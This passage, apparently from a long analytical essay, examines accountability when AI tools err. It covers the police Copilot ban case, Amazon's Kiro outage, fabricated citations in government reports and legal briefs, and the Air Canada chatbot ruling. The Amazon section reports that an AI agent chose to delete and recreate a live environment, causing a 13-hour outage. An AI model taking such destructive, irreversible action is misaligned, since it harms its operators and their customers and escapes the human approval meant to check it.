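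The AI fabrication was only one of the reasons for his departure. Mahmood and the MPs also criticised the exaggerated claims about Amsterdam, and the MPs criticised the force for not consulting local Jewish representatives before the ban. If he had told MPs from the start that a staff member had used Copilot and nobody had checked the result, he would still have faced many of the same complaints, though not the one about his denials.

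#### Who is under investigation

Rachel Watson, head of the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, said in an IOPC (2026) statement that its interest in Guildford would not end with his retirement. On 26 August, after examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, the IOPC (2026) announced that it had told five people it was investigating their conduct.

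| Person | Possible finding | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford, the former chief constable | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure due diligence and the highest level of scrutiny of the 24 October briefing |
| Senior officer who took a lead role in compiling the briefing | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure that it was accurate, and may have misrepresented some information; may also have mishandled sensitive intelligence |
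| Staff member who researched the match | Gross misconduct | Took inaccurate information from AI searches, then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings |
| Senior officer who oversaw the operation | Misconduct | Was not diligent enough, including in engaging with local Jewish communities, and lacked impartiality towards Maccabi fans |
| Another senior officer | Misconduct | Fell short in overseeing the briefing, and lacked balance in references to Maccabi fans |

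These are allegations, and the IOPC stresses that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC will decide at the end of the investigation whether anyone has a case to answer. No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026.

So far, the investigation doesn't follow the pattern of a moral crumple zone. The staff member who ran the searches faces an allegation as serious as the one against the chief constable, but so does the officer who led the writing, and two others are under investigation for their oversight. The staff member is also accused not only of using AI but of doing nothing afterwards to keep the information out. How fair that is depends on whether the staff member knew or should have known that the information was wrong, and whether anyone had given them the job of verifying it. If only the staff member were sanctioned, Elish's description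 would fit much better, because more senior people let unvalidated material into the report.

The force's acting chief constable, Scott Green, also suspended the use of Copilot "until further notice" and promised training, The Jewish Chronicle reported. The suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). Suspending Copilot removes one source of false claims, but an officer could just as easily find a false claim through an ordinary web search and put it in a report. Green's other early decision, to declare the affair a critical incident, addressed this wider problem more directly because it should bring closer oversight from senior officers and the commissioner. Cooke had criticised the force for not making that declaration.

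### The outage that Amazon called user error

At Deloitte and West Midlands Police, people released text that an AI tool had supplied. Amazon's Kiro is an AI agent that works on software systems. In mid-December 2025, one service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it.

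Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The company said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public rebuttal in February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to misconfigured access controls. It said the problem affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

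The two accounts differ more on the cause than on the events. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times included the company's explanation about permissions. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted it by hand, but if few competent engineers would have done so, the AI was an important cause and its involvement was not a coincidence. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

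"User error" is also vague about who made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions, and "broader than expected" suggests that somebody didn't know how broad they were. If someone else configured the access, blaming "the user" attributes that person's mistake to the engineer, which would be a moral crumple zone, at least in how the blame is worded.

But neither the Financial Times nor Amazon mentions any sanction against the engineer. Amazon says it reviews incidents through a process called Correction of Error so that its teams can learn from them. Software companies often avoid punishing people for outages because engineers who fear punishment are less likely to report what went wrong. The lack of a sanction therefore does not indicate an accountability sink, as long as somebody inside the company has to explain the permissions. From outside, the case looks more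 like an accountability sink because Amazon has cleared the tool without identifying anyone who had to answer for the access controls.

Several employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon at first described both incidents as user error and said the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier disruption happened elsewhere in Amazon, but the company did not explain this.

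After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This fits Amazon's position, since a second person can catch a dangerous change whether or not AI is involved. It also restores the check that was missing when the engineers let Kiro act.

#### Why Amazon would want to clear Kiro

Amazon sells access to Kiro for a monthly fee, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* points out. If Kiro's judgement caused the outage, every customer who lets it work on a live system has reason to worry. Attributing the outage to a misconfigured role clears the product and reassures these customers, who can tell themselves that they will be safe as long as they set their own permissions properly.

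The company also had a reason to reassure its own staff. The Financial Times reports that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking how many did. According to Gizmodo, the company steered engineers towards Kiro and away from rival tools that some preferred. A finding that Kiro was at fault would have given these engineers an argument against the policy.

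Deloitte had a similar interest, since it earns money from advising and training clients on AI. Unlike Amazon, it told a government department in writing that AI tools had produced the errors. It had less to lose from saying so, because it could present the mistakes as a failure to review the output and still sell advice on using AI properly.

Amazon's account may be true even though the company has an interest in people believing it. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may also have had an interest, as some of them doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work. The best evidence would be Amazon's internal review of the outage, including the instructions Kiro received and the changes it made, but the company has not published it.

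#### A deleted reference and a disputed rule

Amazon faced this question again in March 2026, after outages on its shopping website and app. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), CNBC later reported that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document before the meeting it was prepared for.

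These reports do not establish who deleted the reference or why. Someone may have corrected a draft that overstated AI's role, which would fit Amazon's statement that only one of the incidents involved AI. Or someone may have wanted to remove an embarrassing phrase. The reason matters beyond the company's reputation, because managers can't tell whether AI is causing more outages if incident reports leave it out.

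In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. In the one that involved an AI tool, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user's error spread too widely. That description is hard to accept as an account of the cause, since the engineer was following the tool's advice. It is more defensible if it refers to fault, because the engineer could perhaps have checked the advice, somebody should have updated the wiki, and better safeguards would have limited the damage.

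The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, had announced by email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon also disputes this. It told Fortune that there was no such requirement, and its rebuttal calls reports of new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools false. Such a rule would have made senior engineers answerable for changes they didn't write. It would also have treated AI-assisted changes as a special risk, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The peer review at AWS, which Amazon itself announced, is a separate measure.

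Review may have been getting weaker in practice, whatever the formal rule. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code altogether. That is one person's impression of a very large company, but if it is accurate, an engineer's colleagues would tolerate unread code until something broke, and the company would then call the failure user error.

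### How typical these cases are

Rest of World collected five cases from the previous two years in which AI errors embarrassed governments, including the Deloitte case. The other four suggest that organisations nearly always correct or withdraw the document, but that particular people face consequences much less often, or at least less publicly.

| Document | Reported errors | What the organisation did | Reported consequences for individuals |
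|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy (2026) | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | Withdrew it after 17 days | The minister promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance |
| US report on children's health (2025) | Nonexistent studies, wrong authors, misread findings | Called the errors "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version within hours | None |
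| Deloitte's health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada (2025) | False citations in a 526-page report | Deloitte reissued it; the province now asks bidders to disclose planned AI use | None |
| Threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (2025) | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | Admitted the errors | None |

ENISA also issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

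By this standard, it was typical for Deloitte Australia to correct its report but unusual for it to give a refund. It was even more unusual for a police force to lose its chief constable. The White House spoke of "formatting issues", much as Deloitte first told its client about "poorly transcribed" citations. Both organisations made invented sources sound like typing mistakes and avoided the question of whether anyone had read the sources.

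None of the five cases clearly fits Elish's prediction, although South Africa's might if the sanctions ended with the drafters. The minister's statement also covered the people who were supposed to check the document. *AI hallucinations force South Africa to withdraw national AI policy*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, links to a story about another possible example, in which a Department of Home Affairs suspended two officials over AI hallucinations in an immigration policy paper. The summary gives neither their rank nor their role, so it is weak evidence that junior staff took the blame.

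Rest of World's list covers official documents whose errors somebody noticed and a journalist reported, so it isn't a random sample. Errors in a private company's internal spreadsheet rarely attract that attention, and a manager can deal with them by privately warning the analyst. If moral crumple zones are common in offices, most of them would be in cases like these, which a list of public scandals would miss. The list also contains no case like Amazon's, in which an AI agent changed a live system.

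The differences between the cases seem to depend less on the AI than on who could demand an explanation. Deloitte had to answer to a client with a contract, and the client got money back. Guildford had to answer to MPs, an inspector and the Home Secretary, who could compare his account with other evidence. Amazon and the White House mainly had to answer to journalists, who could publish what they found but couldn't compel either to name anyone or hand over an internal review.

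## Sanctions from courts and professional bodies

Courts almost never accept AI as an excuse for a false citation. Lawyers have to check the documents they sign, so a judge can find a breach without knowing whether a machine, a colleague or the lawyer invented the citation. The cause matters more when the judge decides how severe the sanction should be, mainly because lawyers have to explain it and some of them lie. Judges publish their reasons, which employers rarely do, so their rulings show unusually clearly how an outside body divides responsibility among people who worked on the same document.

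### The duty behind a signature

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a legal brief to a federal court certifies that its arguments have a proper basis in law, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The test is objective, so a judge doesn't have to find that the lawyer meant to mislead anyone. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama quotes the Supreme Court's description of the signer's responsibility as personal and "nondelegable". A signer who asks someone else to check the brief is still responsible for the result.

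If a brief cites a ruling that doesn't exist, either nobody looked it up or somebody did and let the brief go out anyway. The signer has failed in both cases. In terms of the path model of blame, the signer's obligation to check is in writing, and their capacity to check is rarely in doubt because a search takes a few minutes.

The Nebraska Supreme Court applied this reasoning on 4 December 2026 in State v. Smith (322 Neb. 892), a criminal appeal. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted not checking them well enough and couldn't explain where they came from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not establish the source of the citations. It removed them and the arguments attached to them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated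 that lawyers must verify their filings whether or not they use AI.

The Nebraska Supreme Court had already taken this position in March, in the divorce case *Prososki v. Regan*. The husband's lawyer had filed a brief full of invented cases and quotations, some of them attributed to state statutes. He denied using AI and blamed careless copying from a legal database, a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. The judges did not believe he had filed the wrong draft. The day after filing the original, he had submitted a replacement brief that added a missing section but left the citations unchanged. The judges said their analysis would be the same whether or not he had used AI.

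Federal appeal judges also considered the source of fake citations unimportant in a case covered by *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (Human Resources Director, 2026). They suspected AI, but wrote that they expected accurate work even if the lawyer had "simply made up" the citations himself. Using a reputable tool doesn't help a lawyer much either. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which eight false citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

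The kind of error still matters. Manasco distinguished invented citations from typing errors, which happen despite a lawyer's best efforts, and from disputes about what a real ruling means. Unlike a mistyped page number, a citation to a ruling that doesn't exist shows that the lawyer didn't check the source carefully.

Judges disagree more about a second duty, which forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court. Manasco thought it unclear whether Alabama's version, which requires knowledge, covered lawyers who had merely failed to check. The Nebraska Supreme Court, interpreting a similarly worded rule, sided with courts that treat deliberate avoidance, or a failure to verify the law in a brief, as knowledge. A lawyer who says "I trusted the tool" has therefore nearly admitted the breach in Nebraska, but might have a defence to that charge in Alabama.

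Some courts now ask whoever signs a filing to address the use of AI. Nebraska's federal district court requires each brief to include a certificate that either nobody used generative AI to draft it or a human signatory verified all the generated text, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such rules. One judge declined to strike out a document that lacked the certificate, because it did not seriously misstate the law, but warned that omitting it again could lead to sanctions.

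### Five false citations at Butler Snow

*Johnson v. Dunn* shows how a judge can examine the role of each person in a firm who worked on a document. In May 2025 the law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Two of its motions, both about routine evidence disputes, contained a total of five false citations. Johnson's lawyers spotted them within days.

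William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations he found with ChatGPT and returned the drafts. Cranford checked the new passages for grammar and typos, but not the citations, because he didn't usually check those his supervisors added. He then filed the motions with his own login. William Lunsford, the partner who led the group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes.

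At Butler Snow a senior person put the fabrications in and a subordinate missed them, the reverse of the consultancy example, where an analyst put them into the report and two senior people missed them.

| Who | Part in the motions | The judge's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves, partner | Added the citations from ChatGPT unchecked, against the firm's policy | Tantamount to bad faith | Sanctioned |
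| Cranford, drafter | Signed and filed both motions; didn't know about ChatGPT | Tantamount to bad faith | Sanctioned |
| Lunsford, group leader | Let his name go on both; checked no citations; didn't know about ChatGPT | Tantamount to bad faith | Sanctioned |
| An associate | Name on one motion; received drafts by email but did no work on them | No finding against him | Released |
| Another lawyer | Cranford added her name to one motion by mistake | No finding against her | Released |
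| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers about AI and required checks since June 2023 | Acted reasonably | Released |

Manasco imposed the same sanction on Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, publicly reprimanding them, removing them from the case and referring them to the bodies that license them. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that they also had to give a copy of the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their own firm.

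Manasco judged each lawyer by what he had a duty to do and how easily he could have done it. On a purely causal view, Reeves should have been punished alone, as he had asked, because the other two didn't know he had used ChatGPT. But Manasco found that even a spot check by Cranford would quickly have exposed the problem. Lunsford's seniority counted against him, because he ran a team in which nobody had to check a partner's citations and he had never asked anyone to.

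That habit was also the best argument for leniency towards Cranford. Lunsford testified that he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's additions. An employee in that position must either follow the group's practice or implicitly question the boss. Manasco did not count this in Cranford's favour, presumably because he had signed. Cranford hadn't argued otherwise, and told her there was "no excuse".

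However, a name on the document was not enough by itself. The associate's name was on the first motion, but he had no supervisory role and nothing suggested that he had let anyone else use his signature. Lunsford had routinely let Cranford use his name.

#### Why the firm escaped

Butler Snow's release seems to suggest that a good AI policy protects an employer. In June 2023 the firm had emailed all its lawyers to warn that language models can produce work that looks well researched but is wholly inaccurate. It required written permission to use them for research, "with full checks" of the results. After the false citations came to light, it paid another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings. Twenty-eight lawyers checked them and found no more fabrications. Manasco cited these findings when she decided not to suspend the three lawyers from practising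 in her district.

But the type of motion also helped the firm. Rule 11 requires a judge to hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional. The rule doesn't apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, and both motions in this case were of that type. Manasco therefore had to rely on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent, and she judged the firm only on its own conduct. If Reeves had put the same citations into an ordinary motion, the firm would probably have shared the sanction, whatever its policy said.

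The policy also had gaps. Group leaders could use AI without permission, and the firm's general counsel admitted that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even when a senior lawyer has sent it. A less sympathetic judge could have held the firm partly at fault for this omission, since it left Cranford's habit unchallenged.

Butler Snow also asked for a reduced sanction because real rulings supported the same legal points as the fake ones. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused. A lighter sanction would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusion to skip the checks. The same objection applies to a consultancy that says its findings stand despite the invented references, because even if they do, nobody had checked when the report went out.

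### Juniors, local counsel and firms

In Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, which the High Court decided in June 2025, English judges were gentler with a barrister in her first years of practice. She had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim and denied using AI tools to write it. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be serious enough to justify contempt of court proceedings.

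The High Court decided not to start contempt proceedings against a barrister who had cited non-existent cases. She was very inexperienced and seemed to be working beyond her competence, and the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work might have failed too. The court referred both her and her instructing solicitor to their regulators. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre behind the claim to pay £2,000 each. The High Court also warned the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that in future cases it would ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

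*Ayinde* and *Johnson v. Dunn* are less inconsistent than they look. The English court treated poor supervision as a reason for restraint, while the Alabama court sanctioned a subordinate, Cranford, alongside his supervisors. Cranford had worked with those supervisors for more than two years and could easily have looked up five citations, whereas the English barrister had less experience and less support. Both courts also considered the responsibility of senior lawyers as well as that of their juniors.

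The division is different again when two firms share a case. Lawyers from elsewhere often need local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court, to file documents for them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a November 2026 ruling in Delaware. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing AI fabrications, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The judge did not sanction local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

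He was in much the same position as the consultancy's partner, who signs at the end and sees little of how the work was done. He was still found in breach, so a late arrival doesn't remove the duty to check. It may reduce the sanction, because someone with an hour to read a brief has less chance to catch an error than someone with a week. Accepting responsibility probably helped him too, but it can't be enough by itself, since Cranford also accepted full responsibility and was sanctioned.

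The Pennsylvania case with the eight false citations ended in a similar split. A record of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) shows that the lead lawyer and local counsel had both signed an earlier document, which local counsel filed with his own login. They then filed further documents with false citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, while the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a "lesson" to others.

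Some judges fine every lawyer who signed a faulty filing. *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a Kansas judge fined four lawyers in one patent case for signing documents with fabricated citations and quotations. Firms sometimes pay as well. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that first made such fabrications notorious, a judge sanctioned the lawyers and their firm jointly for $5,000.

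### What makes a sanction heavier or lighter

Dishonesty about an error often does more damage than the error. The lawyer in *Prososki v. Regan* made mistakes in 57 of his 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). When a justice asked whether he had used AI, he said no. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that he later admitted using it and called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment". The court suspended him indefinitely while the disciplinary proceedings continued.

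The US Justice Department drew a similar distinction when it investigated two of its own lawyers. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg Law's reporting, describes two anonymised summaries that the department's Office of Professional Responsibility released on 17 November 2026. One lawyer used AI to draft a court filing that contained invented quotations, then misled the court about it. The office found that the lawyer broke the rules "knowingly and intentionally". Bloomberg Law noted that the summary matched its earlier coverage of a federal civil lawyer in North Carolina, who lost his job in March and later received a formal reprimand from a judge.

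The other lawyer uploaded documents to a public AI program despite an order protecting them, conduct the office called "reckless". This was a breach of confidentiality, not a case of false output. The office referred both cases to a unit that can recommend action by the state bodies that license lawyers, so further sanctions are possible.

In court, the lawyers who get into the worst trouble are often those who refuse to say that AI made the error, whereas the usual worry at work is that people will blame AI as an excuse. In the federal appeal, the judges ordered the lawyer to explain where the false citations had come from. He replied only that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions". The judges said his lack of candour disappointed them, made him pay the other side's legal costs for the sanctions dispute and referred him to a conduct committee.

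Correcting an error quickly works in a lawyer's favour. *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a California lawyer who quickly replaced a brief containing an allegedly invented citation and assured the judge that her firm had acted to prevent a repeat. The judge imposed no sanction for the citation, though he did sanction her and her client for cancelling a deposition at the last minute. But admitting an error doesn't always end the matter. Another lawyer himself told the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that his use of AI had put errors into a brief, and he still had to explain in writing why he should not be sanctioned.

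A Colorado judge sanctioned a lawyer and her firm $3,000 and also awarded legal costs because her behaviour after she learned of possible fabrications had unreasonably prolonged the litigation, according to Mealey's *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct* (2025).

Courts also impose larger fines when a lawyer keeps trying to mislead them. Human Resources Director's *Court fines lawyer $15,000 over AI citations in Starbucks bias case* (2026) reports that an Illinois appeals court fined a lawyer $1,500 for each of ten false citations. He said that he had used "a premier corporate subscription of ChatGPT" and overlooked the errors, but the judges found that he had repeatedly tried to mislead them. They also rejected his plea of inexperience in appeals, which they thought raised doubts about his fitness to practise at all. Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001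 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026) describes a California lawyer who had to pay $1,001 and take a training course after a single incident. A judge in Maine imposed no fine but ordered a lawyer to take a course and set up clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

Reeves, a partner, knew his firm's policy and admitted breaking it. Manasco thought this, together with repeated warnings from the courts, made his conduct particularly serious. The emails that protected the firm therefore counted against him. An employer that writes a clear rule shifts some responsibility onto whoever breaks it, which is fair only if staff have the time to follow it.

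#### An order for C$31,150

In June 2026 Ontario's Law Society Tribunal, which hears cases against the province's lawyers, ordered Shahryar Mazaheri to pay C$31,150 after he submitted arguments, some of which cited non-existent decisions. He had used the chatbot Grok to write them while representing himself in an attempt to lift the suspension of his licence. The tribunal had suspended it in 2024 over his alleged involvement in fraudulent mortgage transactions. Wilson (2026) reports in *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law* that Mazaheri apologised and accepted full responsibility.

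He said he had relied on AI because he couldn't retain a lawyer. The panel called this "a non-explanation", since he was responsible for the documents regardless of who or what had helped him. The sum covers the regulator's legal costs for the failed motions and is not a fine. The panel made no finding of misconduct, but it treated the misuse of AI as a significantly aggravating factor in making him pay the costs in full.

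#### Costs that fall on the client

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska court dismissed the husband's appeal, but in fairness to him it first checked the divorce ruling for obvious errors and found none. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case in which the judge went further and dismissed a claim permanently, but there the evidence suggested that one of the clients had helped produce the fake citations.

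A lawyer can also lose more than a small fine. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who was fined $250 for citing fabricated case law. He was seeking approval to represent a group of claimants, but the judge found that the sanction made him inadequate for that role, which delayed the settlement.

### An airline and its chatbot

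In the lawyers' cases, a person submitted the tool's output to the court. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer received the output directly. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

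Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

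Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada lost and Butler Snow was released partly because the two cases raised different questions. Judge Manasco was deciding whether a firm deserved punishment, so its precautions mattered. The tribunal was deciding who should bear a customer's loss, and it had no evidence that Air Canada had taken adequate precautions. Because the claim was for negligence, an organisation with excellent precautions might have had a better defence, but it could not have won by blaming the chatbot.

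The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. It also didn't have to decide whether anyone inside Air Canada was at fault, so the people who built, tested and approved the chatbot don't appear in its decision.

### Whether fines have worked

The best-known count of these cases is a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on content invented by generative AI. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and most disputes in which a judge never addressed the matter. Soon after *Johnson v. Dunn*, EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* put the database's total at 234 cases worldwide, 144 of them in the United States. By July 2026, according to Human Resources Director, an outside tracker cited in the federal appeal ruling listed more than 1,000.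 Human Resources Director does not name the tracker, but it is probably Charlotin's.

Such totals depend on how strictly the compiler applies the criteria for including cases. Newsroom America found that another list, by Axis Intelligence, counted State v. Smith as an AI incident even though the list's own criteria exclude cases in which the court did not establish where the citations came from.

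Manasco thought the growing number of cases showed that modest fines and public embarrassment had failed. Shipley's *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys* quotes her as writing that a fine would not be enough to put right such serious misconduct. She pointed out that fines mean little if the client keeps the lawyer anyway, and the Alabama attorney general's office had told her that Lunsford was still its counsel of choice. Removing a lawyer from a case prevents the client from keeping that lawyer on it.

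Her conclusion may be right, but the number of cases is poor evidence for it. Far more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and opponents now know to look for fabrications, so the number could rise even if each lawyer had become more careful. The count also includes people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of a sanction. A proper test of deterrence would require knowing how many filings involve AI, or comparing courts that impose heavy sanctions with similar courts that don't.

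Individual cases show that warnings often fail. Reeves had every reason to know the risk, yet twice in one week he failed to check his citations. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) describes an Ohio case in which a judge held two lawyers in contempt for repeated violations, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline. Cases have continued since *Johnson v. Dunn*, although lawyers wrote some of the later briefs before they could have read that decision.

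A larger fine can work only if lawyers think of it while drafting, and those who believe a citation is real don't see themselves as taking a risk. Butler Snow's new procedure may therefore do more good than the reprimands, because it requires someone to confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant before anything goes to a court, however confident the drafter is.

### What is different about law

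Lawyers work under unusually close scrutiny because their opponents gain by finding mistakes in a brief and the judge can look up the rulings it cites. Johnson's lawyers exposed the first false citations eight days after Butler Snow filed them. Deloitte's report had no opponent looking for mistakes, and its false references were found partly by luck.

Fake citations are also among the easiest errors to prove, because a court can check whether the ruling exists and the lawyer can't claim a difference of professional opinion. If a consultant's AI tool uses a poor forecasting method, experts may argue for months about whether it was an error, and a court would find it much harder to say that any reasonable check would have caught it.

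The courts' strictness also depends on lawyers being licensed. A judge can sanction Cranford directly, whatever his employer thinks, and can make him tell the judges in his other cases. An analyst without a licence usually answers only to an employer, which may have its own reasons to blame the analyst or to keep quiet. A lawyer who refuses to sign a partner's unchecked draft can cite a rule and a list of sanctioned lawyers, but an analyst who delays a partner's report has neither. The courts' reasoning therefore supports blaming the analyst for a superior's text only where the firm has given junior staff real authority to stop it.

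## Incentives to check, to disclose and to delegate

Whoever checks an AI-written draft gives up their time, while most of the benefit goes to the employer and its clients. Workers can therefore have good reason to skip a check that their employer would want, even if blaming the AI would not help them. They have more reason to skip it when blaming the AI does work, when deadlines are tight and, more surprisingly, when the tools are better. Workers also have a reason to hide their AI use, because admitting it often loses them some trust straight away, while hiding it does them no harm unless someone finds out.

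### A model of one check

Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to check an AI-written draft, which contains a serious error with probability p. Checking takes c hours and catches a share q of errors. If an error reaches the client, someone traces it to the analyst with probability d, and the analyst then receives a sanction S, measured as the hours of extra work the analyst would do to avoid it. Blaming the AI reduces the sanction by a fraction m.

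Checking lowers the chance of a delivered error by p × q, and each delivered error costs the analyst d × S × (1 − m) on average. An analyst who cares only about time and sanctions will therefore check if

p × q × d × S × (1 − m) > c

The figures in this example are invented. Let p = 0.10, q = 0.8, d = 0.5, S = 40 hours and c = 1 hour. If the analyst cannot blame the AI (m = 0), a check saves the analyst 1.6 hours on average and takes one, so it is worth doing. If blaming the AI halves the sanction (m = 0.5), the check saves only 0.8 hours and the analyst skips it. Checking is no longer worthwhile once m exceeds 0.375.

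Now suppose a delivered error leads to corrections, refunds and lost business worth 100 hours of the organisation's time. A check saves the organisation 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 hours on average, whether or not anyone accepts the analyst's excuse.

| Situation | Saved for the analyst | Cost to the analyst | Does the analyst check? | Saved for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse (m = 0) | 1.6 hours | 1 hour | Yes | 8 hours |
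| Blaming the AI halves the sanction (m = 0.5) | 0.8 | 1 | No | 8 |
| Using AI makes the sanction 50% heavier (m = −0.5) | 2.4 | 1 | Yes | 8 |
| No excuse, tight deadline | 1.6 | 2 | No | 8 |
| Heavier sanction for AI use, tight deadline | 2.4 | 2 | Yes | 8 |
| No excuse, better tool (p = 0.05) | 0.8 | 1 | No | 4 |

A deadline raises c because the analyst has to take the hour from something else, such as another client's work or an evening at home. Doubling c stops the analyst from checking even when nobody accepts the AI as an excuse. If observers punish AI errors more harshly than other errors, m is negative and the analyst has more reason to check.

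A firm that announces that it will never accept "the AI did it" as an excuse leaves most of the gap between its own incentive to check and the analyst's. Even when m is zero, the analyst loses 20 hours on average from a delivered error, while the organisation loses 100. The organisation gains from any check that takes less than 8 hours, but the analyst will do only those that take less than 1.6.

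Organisations can have too little incentive to check AI output, since clients and the public bear some of the harm from their errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies using AI will check too little whenever liability is imperfect. One reason is that each company pays for its own checks, while others share the benefit of the resulting tools and precedents.

The model leaves out professional pride. An analyst who would spend 10 hours to avoid sending out a wrong report, even without a sanction, gains an additional benefit equivalent to 0.8 hours from each check. That is enough to make checking worthwhile when blaming the AI halves the sanction. Many people probably check their work out of professional pride.

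### How realistic the figures are

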